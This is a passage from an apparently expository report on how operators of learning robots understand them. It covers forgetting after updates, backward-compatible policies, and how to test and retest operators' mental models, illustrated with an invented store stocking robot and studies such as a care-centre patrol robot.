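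Two experiments with 20 people each compared versions of this interface. In the first, participants taught the robot to sand the top of a box but not its corner protectors. Four versions showed the identified area through a headset, and a fifth showed nothing. Participants rated their understanding of what the robot had learned much higher with this feedback, but three of the four headset versions were more mentally demanding than no feedback. Participants complained about the narrow field of view and a picture that kept changing.

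In the second experiment, which used a curved chair, the researchers added a tablet and a projector that displayed the identified area on the chair. People who selected the points on the tablet reported understanding more than those without feedback, and found the work no more demanding. Those who guided the arm by hand and then used the tablet found it more demanding. The extra effort therefore seems to come from how people have to use the display, and a manufacturer can reduce it without removing the feedback.

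Nobody tested whether the participants' understanding was accurate. The version without feedback also gave people no way to correct the result, which probably lowered their scores on questions such as whether they knew how to influence it. The robot fitted a geometric surface, which a projector can show completely, whereas no picture can show everything a learned policy would do.

The clerk can still test what she taught. Suppose she shows the robot five times how to put a new cereal box on shelf 2. She may believe that the robot can now shelve this cereal anywhere, when it has learned only to move to that spot. If she moves the crate to shelf 5 and predicts the result before she presses "Start", one attempt may expose her mistake. She would learn less from a success, since the robot might fail on the next try.

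### When the robot goes on learning in use

When learning something new makes a robot worse at an old task, people can't see the change until they ask it to do the old task again. The best evidence on how people deal with this comes from *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023). In this study, 60 students each taught a physical mobile robot with an arm to recognise 25 household objects by name, but not to handle them. Each student taught five objects in each of five sessions, which were about six days apart on average. After each lesson, the students put objects on a table and asked the robot to point to the one they named.

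The students did not know that the robot used one of three learning methods. Each method was used with 20 students. The table gives the share of requests for which the robot pointed to the right object.

| What the robot trained on | Session 1 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current session's objects | About 50% | About 25% |
| The current objects, with a stored summary of each earlier one | About 50% | About 50% |
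| All images from all sessions | About 60% | About 45% |

With the forgetful method, trust fell from 2.5 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the usability score fell from 73 to 59 out of 100. With the other two methods, usability did not change significantly and trust mostly held steady. People did notice that something was wrong, but a person who trusts the robot less with everything has not learned that it still recognises this week's objects and has forgotten last week's.

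Some of them would have had trouble finding out, because in later sessions many users of the forgetful robot tested it on more new objects than old ones. This made the robot look better than it was. A clerk who has just taught the robot to recognise a new cereal, for example, would naturally test it on the cereal and not on the soup it learned earlier.

Few people responded in a way that could have helped. Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, analysed the teaching of 40 people, apparently from the same experiment. Eighteen retaught an object that the robot had just got wrong in the current session, but only six ever retaught one from an earlier session. In the last session with the forgetful robot, people with experience of programming robots showed each object about 11 times, compared with 3 times for the others,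 but got no better results. Showing more pictures was a reasonable guess about how machines learn. But to help the robot recognise an old spoon again, they would have had to show it the spoon, not extra pictures of a new stapler.

Participants also named objects inconsistently. None of the 25 objects got the same name from everyone, and a quarter of the participants gave one name to at least two different objects, such as "cup" for a green cup, a red cup and a mug. In a store with several clerks, one might teach the robot to call some items "small tins" while another teaches it to call the same items "tuna", and neither would know what the other had taught.

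A manufacturer should also not assume that a robot will learn as well from customers as it did in the manufacturer's own tests. The two better methods had exceeded 90% in earlier tests by researchers, but reached only about 45% to 60% when students taught the robot. The students showed each object about five times, and Ayub and colleagues suspect the method that retrained on everything needed far more pictures.

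#### Whether old lessons stay in the training

Researchers disagree less than it seems about how much robot foundation models forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* found small losses, but only with replay, which means mixing some old data into the new training. Without replay, the same models lost an average of 56 to 76 percentage points on earlier tasks. *Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) also found severe forgetting in a model that trained on one task after another without replay.

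Replay can work with a small share of the old recordings. In tests on real arms, Zhu and colleagues found that keeping 2% prevented an average loss, while keeping 0.2% led to a loss of about 9 points out of 100. The training also has to use the recordings often enough. When only 5% of the batches came from old tasks, the average loss was 21 points. A buyer who asks whether the robot rehearses old tasks should therefore also ask for test results on those tasks.

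Lost abilities may also come back. In the simulations, a little further training on an old task quickly restored the ability to do it. A clerk who permanently crosses soup off her list after one bad week may be doing work by hand that the robot can do again. Repeating a few old tasks after every round of learning would reveal both losses and recoveries.

### When the manufacturer replaces the policy

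The clerk does not cause updates and may not know when one has happened. She can notice an update from the software version on the screen, but she can't tell from it which of her expectations are now wrong.

Suppose the stocking robot's old policy succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and its new policy at 88. For simplicity, assume each policy either always succeeds or always fails at a given task.

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
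|---|---|---|
| **Old policy succeeded** | 74 | 6 |
| **Old policy failed** | 14 | 6 |

The clerk has learned which 20 tasks the old policy fails at. She does those by hand and leaves the other 80 to the robot. After the update, she carries on as before. She still does all 20 by hand, although the robot can now do 14 of them, and the robot now fails at 6 of the tasks that she leaves unwatched.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, offer a way to put a price on this. In their experiments, a person earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation from a computer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Doing the task without the computer's advice earned nothing and cost nothing. With the same prices, the 100 tasks come to:

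| Policy | What the clerk knows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | All its failures | $3.20 |
| New | Only the old policy's failures | $2.00 |
| New | The 6 new failures as well | $2.96 |
| New | Everything that changed | $3.52 |

The better policy makes the clerk and the robot worse as a team until she learns what has changed. Warning her about the new failures isn't enough, because she would still do 14 tasks by hand unnecessarily. With a more modest update that succeeded at 84 tasks and still did everything the old policy could, the team would never fall below $3.20, even if nobody told her about the update.

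Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if the new version gets everything right that the old one got right. They measure how close an update comes to this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

For the stocking robot, this score is 74/80, or 92.5%. The average success rate cannot replace it, because 88 successes could include anywhere from 68 to all 80 of the old ones.

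#### What happened when people met an update

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers and an invented task. A program recommended whether to label objects as defective, and it was wrong about objects with certain features, such as blue squares. People could learn this pattern from experience. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the program's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors; for example, the program might now fail only on small blue squares. For another, it introduced errors on objects the program used to get right.

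The compatible update improved the combined results of person and program, but the incompatible one made them worse than with no update, because people had to relearn the pattern of errors. The program was not a robot, and its errors followed a rule that a person could put into words. Relearning would probably take longer with a learned policy.

Ordinary training does little to keep updates compatible. Bansal and colleagues took programs that predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, and retrained them on 25 times as much data. All the programs improved, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. The team then changed the training to penalise an error more heavily if the old version had been right about the same case. Up to a point, this raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy. The method would need some adapting for a robot that learns by imitation, because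 there is no single right answer for each camera image. During training, replaying recordings of tasks that the old policy did well serves a similar purpose.

Averages hide losses on real robots as well. Zhu and colleagues compared five policies, each trained on one task, with a single policy trained on all five. The average score fell only from 87 to 83 with the single policy, but one task fell from 100 to 33 while another rose from 52 to 92. An operator who depended on the first task would have seen a large drop. A developer who tests only what an update adds can miss even larger losses. In one of Garg and colleagues' tests, further training brought a robot foundation model to 93% success on its new tasks, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 91% to 17%. On six of those earlier tasks, it fell to zero.

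#### People expect updates to help

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 people corrected a simulated agent's moves on a grid, and a program then offered them a changed policy. Most saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. The researchers had told everyone that an update could make the agent worse.

When the new policy was worse overall, only 42% of people who saw both policies on the board they had just corrected chose correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Of those who saw a board on which the two policies differed most, 73% chose correctly. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen. People may have been inclined to believe in these updates because they had supplied the corrections themselves. A clerk who receives an update from the manufacturer has less personal stake in it, though she has probably heard that it is an improvement.

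A manufacturer may need to show the clerk where an update does the most harm, as well as where it makes the largest difference. If the update helps a great deal with soup and does some harm with jars, a clip of the soup would only confirm what she already expects, so she also needs to see a clip of the jars.

### A procedure for an update

Before training the new policy, the manufacturer of the stocking robot should save a working copy of the old one and a fixed list of test cases. The list should include every task that the instructions describe as safe to leave to the robot, and every task where a failure could cause harm. If the product range is large, the manufacturer will have to test a selection of products. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) addresses this problem for software updates to cars, using a simulated driver assistance system as an example. Its simulation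 can detect a failure without running to the end, which leaves more time for other tests.

The tester then runs both policies from the same starting arrangements and sorts the results into the four groups in the table above. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) sorts simulated robot attempts in this way, although it compares runs with and without a sudden change in the scene, not old and new versions. One of its 14 policies succeeded in only about a quarter of attempts without the change. With the change, its overall success rate fell by 11 percentage points, the smallest drop of any policy, but it failed in 56% of the cases it had been able to do, the largest share of any policy.

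Real tasks succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so comparing two policies on a single attempt each is misleading. If every one of 100 tasks had a true success rate of 80%, two identical policies would appear to differ on about 32 of them. The new policy would seem to have lost 16 tasks and gained 16. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), in which AI agents repeatedly revise a robot's policy, runs each apparently lost task twice more before counting the loss. If a task counts as lost only when both repeats fail, fewer than one of the 16 false losses would remain on average. But a real fall from 80% to 40% would usually be missed too, since the new policy has only a 22% chance of failing all three attempts. Missing such a fall may be acceptable for soup tins, but for glass jars the manufacturer should repeat the full test of 100 attempts.

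Next, the manufacturer has to decide what to do about the real losses. It can train again with more of the old recordings, hold the update back, or block the lost tasks on the order screen. If it goes ahead, the clerk needs a notice about the tasks she actually gives the robot. For an invented update, it might read:

> Version 3.3 replaces version 3.2 tonight. Cereal boxes on the bottom shelf now need to be shelved by hand, because the new version shelved 4 of 20 in tests and the old one shelved 17. You can now leave the soup tins on the top shelf to the robot, because the new version shelved 19 of 20 and the old one shelved 6. There is no clear change with glass jars. The new version dropped 11 of 100 and the old one dropped 9, so you still need to stay two metres away.

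The cereal boxes are the dangerous entry, because the clerk has good reason to think that she can leave them alone. Reading a notice is not enough for tasks like this, so a trainer can repeat the exercise with paused clips, using recordings of both versions at the bottom shelf. The order screen should block cereal boxes for that shelf until she predicts the new results correctly. She doesn't need to practise again with the jars, and she would probably stop paying attention if the trainer made her repeat the whole course after every update.

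Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining people can always keep up with updates. Developers may release them often, each one may change behaviour in many places at once, and the changes may be impossible to summarise in terms a person can understand. Those are good reasons to release fewer updates and to prefer compatible ones. A manufacturer that can't write a notice explaining what its update changed does not know what changed, and it would be safer to leave the old policy running until it does.

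Even a careful test can miss a problem, so the chain could try the new version in one store for a few weeks and keep the old one ready to reinstall. During that time, the supervisor would be watching two versions that look alike on the screen but may fail at different tasks. The screen should therefore show the version number beside each store's picture and list the tasks on which the two versions differ.

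## Testing whether operators understand the robot

A store that blocks an order until the clerk can predict the robot's results needs a test, and someone has to decide what to ask and what score is good enough. A five-week study in a care centre suggests that her manager would learn little about what she knows by simply asking whether she understands the robot.

### Five kinds of test

The table gives an example of each method for the invented stocking robot.

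| Method | What the tester asks the clerk | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | Will the robot get this jar onto the shelf? | A right answer for a wrong reason |
| Question about mechanism | How does the robot detect that someone is near? | Whether she can use the knowledge at work |
| Thinking aloud | What do you think the robot is doing, as you watch it? | Beliefs that she never puts into words |
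| Freezing a simulation or recording | The screen is now blank. What was in the gripper, why did the arm stop, and what will it do next? | Anything outside the scenes shown |
| Self-rating | How well do you understand the robot, from 1 to 7? | Whether she is right |

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) compares many methods of testing how well people understand a system. Asking people to predict what the system will do gives a quick view of their mental model, but the tester needs a clear reason for choosing the situations they are asked about. Asking them to think aloud gives a much richer picture, but what they say takes a long time to transcribe and analyse. The paper recommends using more than one method because the results may disagree. In one study it cites, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. In another, people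 controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong.

#### Right for the wrong reason

An operator can correctly predict what a robot will do while holding a false belief about it. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a study of a real car on a private test track. A planner trained on 80 hours of human driving chose the car's path. The researchers added a display of the situations that the planner's network detected, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle", and had the safety drivers think aloud.

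The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the reason. In a simple prediction test, he could have said "It will stop at the cone" and been right every time. But the display showed a high probability of a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place.

The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, but only because a separate emergency system braked each time. The planner received no data about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit one. Someone who expected the car to stop would have predicted its behaviour correctly while badly overestimating how much protection there was.

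A tester can expose such beliefs by asking what would happen if one thing changed. For example, asking a driver "Would the car stop here without the cone?" shows whether the driver thinks the cone made it stop. For the stocking robot, the tester can ask about changes that the manufacturer has already tried, such as the wider gap on shelf 3.

Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of these events to 9 staff of the car company Motional and 30 members of the public. Before and after seeing the display, participants chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and rated their confidence in both answers. People whose choice of reason improved also tended to predict better, which supports using predictions as a measure of the mental model. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because everyone saw the display, which pointed towards the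 right answers. Answering the same questions twice may also have helped.

#### Stopping the action

People may know a fact but fail to think of it when it matters. *From Concept to Action* (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, 2024) distinguishes a driver's general mental model, which is what the driver knows about the car, from the model the driver applies in a particular situation. A clerk may be able to say that the robot drops jars but still not notice that it is holding one.

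The usual way to test the applied model is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The tester freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, hides the screen and asks the operator what was there, what it meant and what would happen next. Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi examined 14 reviews of ways to measure situation awareness, which together cover more than 477 studies. SAGAT had the most evidence that it measures what it is meant to, although there were concerns about its practicality. Self-ratings did poorly, since most studies that compared them with SAGAT found no significant correlation.

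Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth consider SAGAT feasible only in a simulation, because real traffic can't be paused. Recordings are a reasonable substitute. Kenny and colleagues tested 99 people with clips from public roads in Las Vegas. Of these, 51 saw the planner's display and 48 saw only the car's speed and steering. People with the display did much better on clips in which the car behaved surprisingly. On ordinary clips the groups did not differ significantly, though people with the display scored about half a standard deviation lower on why the car was acting as it did. The lower scores may be due to chance, but a single average over all the clips would have hidden both the benefit and the possible harm. Testers should therefore score surprising and ordinary situations separately.

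Another weakness of these clips was that a person was driving. For safety reasons, the planner only ran in the background, so the researchers picked moments when the person's driving resembled the planner's. The manufacturer of the stocking robot should use recordings of the robot acting on its own.

#### Confidence as a substitute for knowledge

People can even give higher ratings to explanations that help them less. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used four kinds of explanation to try to identify the goals of software agents that had learned by trial and error. They were right 34.9% of the time on average, and with two of the four kinds they did about as well as they would have by guessing. Their accuracy was only weakly related to their confidence and was unrelated to most of their ratings of the explanations. The kind of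 explanation they rated lowest in every category produced the second-highest accuracy.

### A patrol robot in a care centre

These were short tests with clips or simulated agents. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed people who worked alongside a real robot for five weeks. The robot patrolled patients' rooms day and night in a rehabilitation unit mostly for elderly people. It sent an alert to the nursing staff's phones if it found someone on the floor, someone standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. It travelled more than 78 kilometres and entered rooms 7,656 times.

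The study included 9 nurses and 22 nursing assistants. They completed a total of 105 questionnaires, before a hands-on tutorial, straight after it, and then weekly. The questionnaire had six questions, each with five possible answers. Some were about behaviour, such as what the robot does after it reports a closed door, and others were about mechanism, such as how it detects a standing person. After each answer, people rated how sure they were from 1 to 7 and said how they knew.

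The share of correct answers measured objective understanding. The ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, measured subjective understanding. Gebellí and colleagues also separated features that staff had some way to learn about from features that they did not. For the 19 people who answered both before and after the tutorial, the averages were:

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
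| Explained features, objective | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Explained features, subjective | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Unexplained features, objective | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Unexplained features, subjective | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The tutorial taught people something about what it covered. It also made them feel they understood things it hadn't covered, but their correct answers about those things rose only slightly, and that rise could easily be due to chance.

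#### What happened with use

Gebellí and colleagues then compared understanding with how many hours each person had been logged in to the robot's app. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two measures do not rise or fall together.

| Correlation with hours of use | Subjective understanding | Objective understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Features staff could learn about | 0.62 | 0.10 (not significant) |
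| Features staff could not learn about | 0.30 | −0.40 |

People who had used the robot more were more confident about everything. They did not reliably know more about the features they could learn about, and they did worse on the ones they couldn't. Gebellí and colleagues suspect that the robot sometimes worked in a way people did not expect, and that nothing corrected their first guess. The reasons staff gave fit this account. Throughout the five weeks, they often explained medium-confidence answers with "I guess it".

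The pattern was similar but less clear for time spent working near the robot. Staff who had worked with it for at least a month felt surer than those in their first week, but their scores were almost the same. None of these differences was statistically significant.

#### How much weight the numbers can bear

Someone who guesses among five answers will be right 20% of the time, so a score of 0.2 indicates no knowledge. The scores before the tutorial, 0.13 and 0.24, are close to that. For the score of 0.42 after the tutorial, a common correction for guessing, (score − 0.2) / 0.8, gives about 0.28. This means we would expect a score of 0.42 if people knew the answer about 28% of the time and guessed otherwise.

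The scores are also based on very few questions. The two on explained features are nearly identical in the published questionnaire, and both are about what happens when someone presses the "I handle it" button. For people who had worked with the robot, only two questions covered features they could not learn about: how it detects a standing person and how it detects a closed door. A nurse can be wrong about both and still respond correctly to an alert. The fall in objective understanding is therefore good evidence that false beliefs can persist or spread, but it doesn't show that experienced staff became worse at working with the robot.

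Different people answered from week to week because of shifts and holidays. The correlations treat the 67 questionnaires as independent, although they came from at most 31 people, so the results are less certain than they appear. Nobody assigned the hours of use, so the keenest users may have differed from the rest to begin with.

The robot navigated using conventional software rather than a learned policy. A learned policy would probably not make the problem smaller, since operators would have even fewer rules to discover, but nobody has run the same study with one.

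Comparing subjective and objective scores directly is also risky because they come from different scales. The gap between a subjective score of 0.53 and an objective score of 0.42, for example, does not measure overconfidence. Gebellí and colleagues compare only the trends. To measure overconfidence, a tester can ask operators for their confidence as a percentage and compare it with the percentage of answers they get right.

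### What experience corrects

Drivers' understanding does improve with experience in some studies. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) followed drivers new to adaptive cruise control through their first six months with the car. Their understanding improved, mainly because they learned more about the system's limitations.

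The care centre gave a different result, probably because of what people could see. A driver whose car fails to slow down learns about the limitation immediately. A nurse who has the wrong idea of how the robot detects a closed door gets the same alert as a nurse who has the right one. Experience seems to correct a belief only when the belief leads to a visible surprise. A clerk working with the stocking robot would therefore soon learn roughly how often jars fall, but might remain wrong about why.

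The drivers made progress, but their questionnaire scores did not predict how they responded to unusual situations in a simulator. One group knew a lot but had little confidence in their knowledge. A clerk who underrated her knowledge in this way would waste time watching tins that the robot handles well, and a test for overconfidence alone would not identify her.

Experience can also narrow what people remember. In *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025) tested 29 people who were new to Drive Pilot, a system that drives the car by itself under certain conditions. The participants answered a questionnaire before they knew anything about the system, after a short instructional video, and after a drive on a German motorway. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth scored the accuracy of participants' beliefs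 separately from their completeness, meaning how much of the system they covered.

Accuracy and completeness both improved after the video. After the drive, accuracy improved again but completeness fell, especially for limitations that had not come up on the road. Drivers in the cruise control studies also forgot limitations they had not met, but here it took only one drive. If a test covered only ordinary nights, the clerk's scores would keep improving while she forgot about the camera mount.

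Few other studies are comparable to these. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most research on robots in public places looks at isolated encounters or combines different users, and seldom follows the same people over time. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind users of a navigation robot through three sessions in three weeks, but it examined when they let the robot deal with other people. *Not Just Novelty* (2024) covers 120 sessions in which 12 people used an AI writing system. They described the system in much the same way before and after becoming familiar with it, most often as a "tool". This shows that their impression was stable, but not whether they had learned when the system fails.

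### A test of twenty situations

The manufacturer of the stocking robot could build a prediction test from its own recordings. It might pick 20 situations, 10 that end in success and 10 that end in failure. Failures are rarer than that on a normal night, but with only two in the test, the manufacturer would learn almost nothing about whether the clerk can foresee them.

The outcome has to be fairly predictable, or operators can be marked wrong because of bad luck. If the robot shelves a certain jar in 7 of 10 attempts, "It will succeed" is a sensible answer even for the clip in which the jar falls. The manufacturer should therefore choose situations that came out the same way in nearly every attempt, say at least 18 of 20. For less predictable situations, it can ask how many attempts out of ten will succeed.

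The clerk should not have seen the clips in training. The tester tells her that the test contains more failures than a normal night, but not how many, since otherwise she would have good reason to expect success most of the time. Each clip stops before the outcome is visible, and she answers four questions:

1. Will the robot succeed?
2. How sure are you, from 50% to 100%?
3. If it fails, what will happen?
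4. What would you do?

Asking the first two questions separately avoids the scoring problem in Sheidlower and colleagues' study. The third reveals some answers that are right for the wrong reason. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, people predicted whether an image-recognition program would label a picture correctly, rated their confidence, and labelled the picture themselves. A tester could similarly ask the clerk whether she would find the shelf difficult herself. If her predictions for the robot always match her answers about herself, she is probably still picturing the robot as a human shelf-stacker.

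#### What a score of 70% means

Suppose the clerk foresees 9 of the 10 successes and 5 of the 10 failures. She has 14 of 20 right, or 70%. To estimate how often she would be right at work, we have to weight the two results by how often the robot succeeds:

accuracy at work = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Here q is the robot's success rate, s is the share of successes she foresees and f is the share of failures she foresees. For a robot that succeeds 80% of the time, this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

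If a robot succeeds at 80% of its tasks, an operator who always expects success will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the robot, and will not foresee a single failure. On a test with equal numbers of successes and failures, the same operator would score 50%. Overall accuracy at work is therefore a poor basis for a pass mark, because most of the cases it counts are successes.

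The clerk's average confidence was 90%, so she was overconfident by 20 percentage points (90 − 70). If she was about equally sure of every answer, all of her overconfidence came from the failures, because she was right about 90% of the successes but only 50% of the failures. At work, the total gap would shrink to 8 points because failures are rarer there, but she would be just as unprepared for each failure.

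### A pass rule

The pass mark should start from what the store can tolerate. In a night of 200 attempts with an 80% success rate, the robot fails about 40 times. If the store accepts at most 8 failures that catch the clerk unprepared, she has to foresee at least

1 − 8/40 = 80% of failures, or 8 of the 10 in the test.

Someone who predicts failure every time would meet this condition, so the test must also limit false alarms. If the clerk can make at most about 50 needless checks among the 160 successes, she must correctly predict at least about 110 of them, or 69%, which rounds to 7 of 10.

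| | Failures foreseen in the test | Accuracy at work | Unforeseen failures per night | Needless checks per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague who always expects success | 0 of 10 | 80% | 40 | 0 |
| The clerk | 5 of 10 | 82% | 20 | 16 |
| Someone who only just passes | 8 of 10 | 72% | 8 | 48 |

The person who barely passes the test is right less often than the colleague who knows nothing, but is much safer to leave alone with the robot. These figures assume that the failures in the test resemble those at work. They are also somewhat optimistic, because some real failures give no noticeable warning.

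The test should also check for overconfidence, because a clerk who is certain has no reason to look again or call the supervisor. With 20 questions, a workable limit seems to be that average confidence can exceed the score by up to 10 percentage points. A stricter limit would fail too many people by chance. Even with this one, a person who is 85% sure of every answer, and is right 85% of the time, would fail about one test in 15.

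The complete rule for this robot would then be:

- at least 8 of 10 failures foreseen
- at least 7 of 10 successes foreseen
- average confidence no more than 10 points above the score
- no mistake about a failure that could injure someone

The clerk fails the test by foreseeing too few of the robot's failures and by being overconfident. The numbers apply only to this robot and this store. If a robot failed 4 times a night, a clerk could foresee none of the failures and still stay within the tolerance of 8 surprises, so only the condition about injuries would matter.

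Someone who answers by tossing a coin has about a 1% chance of meeting the first two conditions. But with only 10 failures in the test, a person who would foresee just 60% of failures in the long run still has a 17% chance of getting at least 8 right. With 30 failures and a pass mark of 24, that chance falls to about 2%. The longer test may be worth the time for a supervisor who looks after twelve stores. If the clerk's result is close to the pass mark, the tester can add a second set of clips.

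Operators' actions can also differ from their predictions, as the drivers in the simulator showed, so the test should end at the real robot with a staged problem, such as an arm pressed against a shelf. The trainer then watches whether the operator presses the stop button or tries to pull the arm free.

If most clerks get the same clip wrong, the instructions or the screen are probably at fault. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that 10 to 12 representative people are enough for a close study of mental models, so a manufacturer could find such clips before selling any robots. Showing people the right answers afterwards helps teach them, but those clips can't then be used to test them again.

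### When to test again

No study has established how long an operator's understanding lasts. Some drivers lost track of limitations after one motorway trip, which suggests that the first retest should come early, perhaps after a month. It should concentrate on failures that the clerk has not met in that time, so it can leave out falling jars if she has already dealt with several. The store can use the robot's records to identify the failures she has not met.

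After an update, clerks should retake the test on the tasks it changed. They should also retake it after a change in the store, such as new shelving or lighting, once the manufacturer has checked how the robot copes with it. A clerk who returns after several months away should be retested too. So should anyone surprised by a failure, because someone with one false belief about the robot may have others.

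After that, the time between tests can depend on the results. If a clerk foresees as many rare failures after six months as she did after one, the next test can wait a year. If the number has dropped from 9 to 6, she needs a reminder now and another test within three months. Experienced operators still need testing, since the care staff who had used their robot most were also the most confident about features nobody had explained to them.
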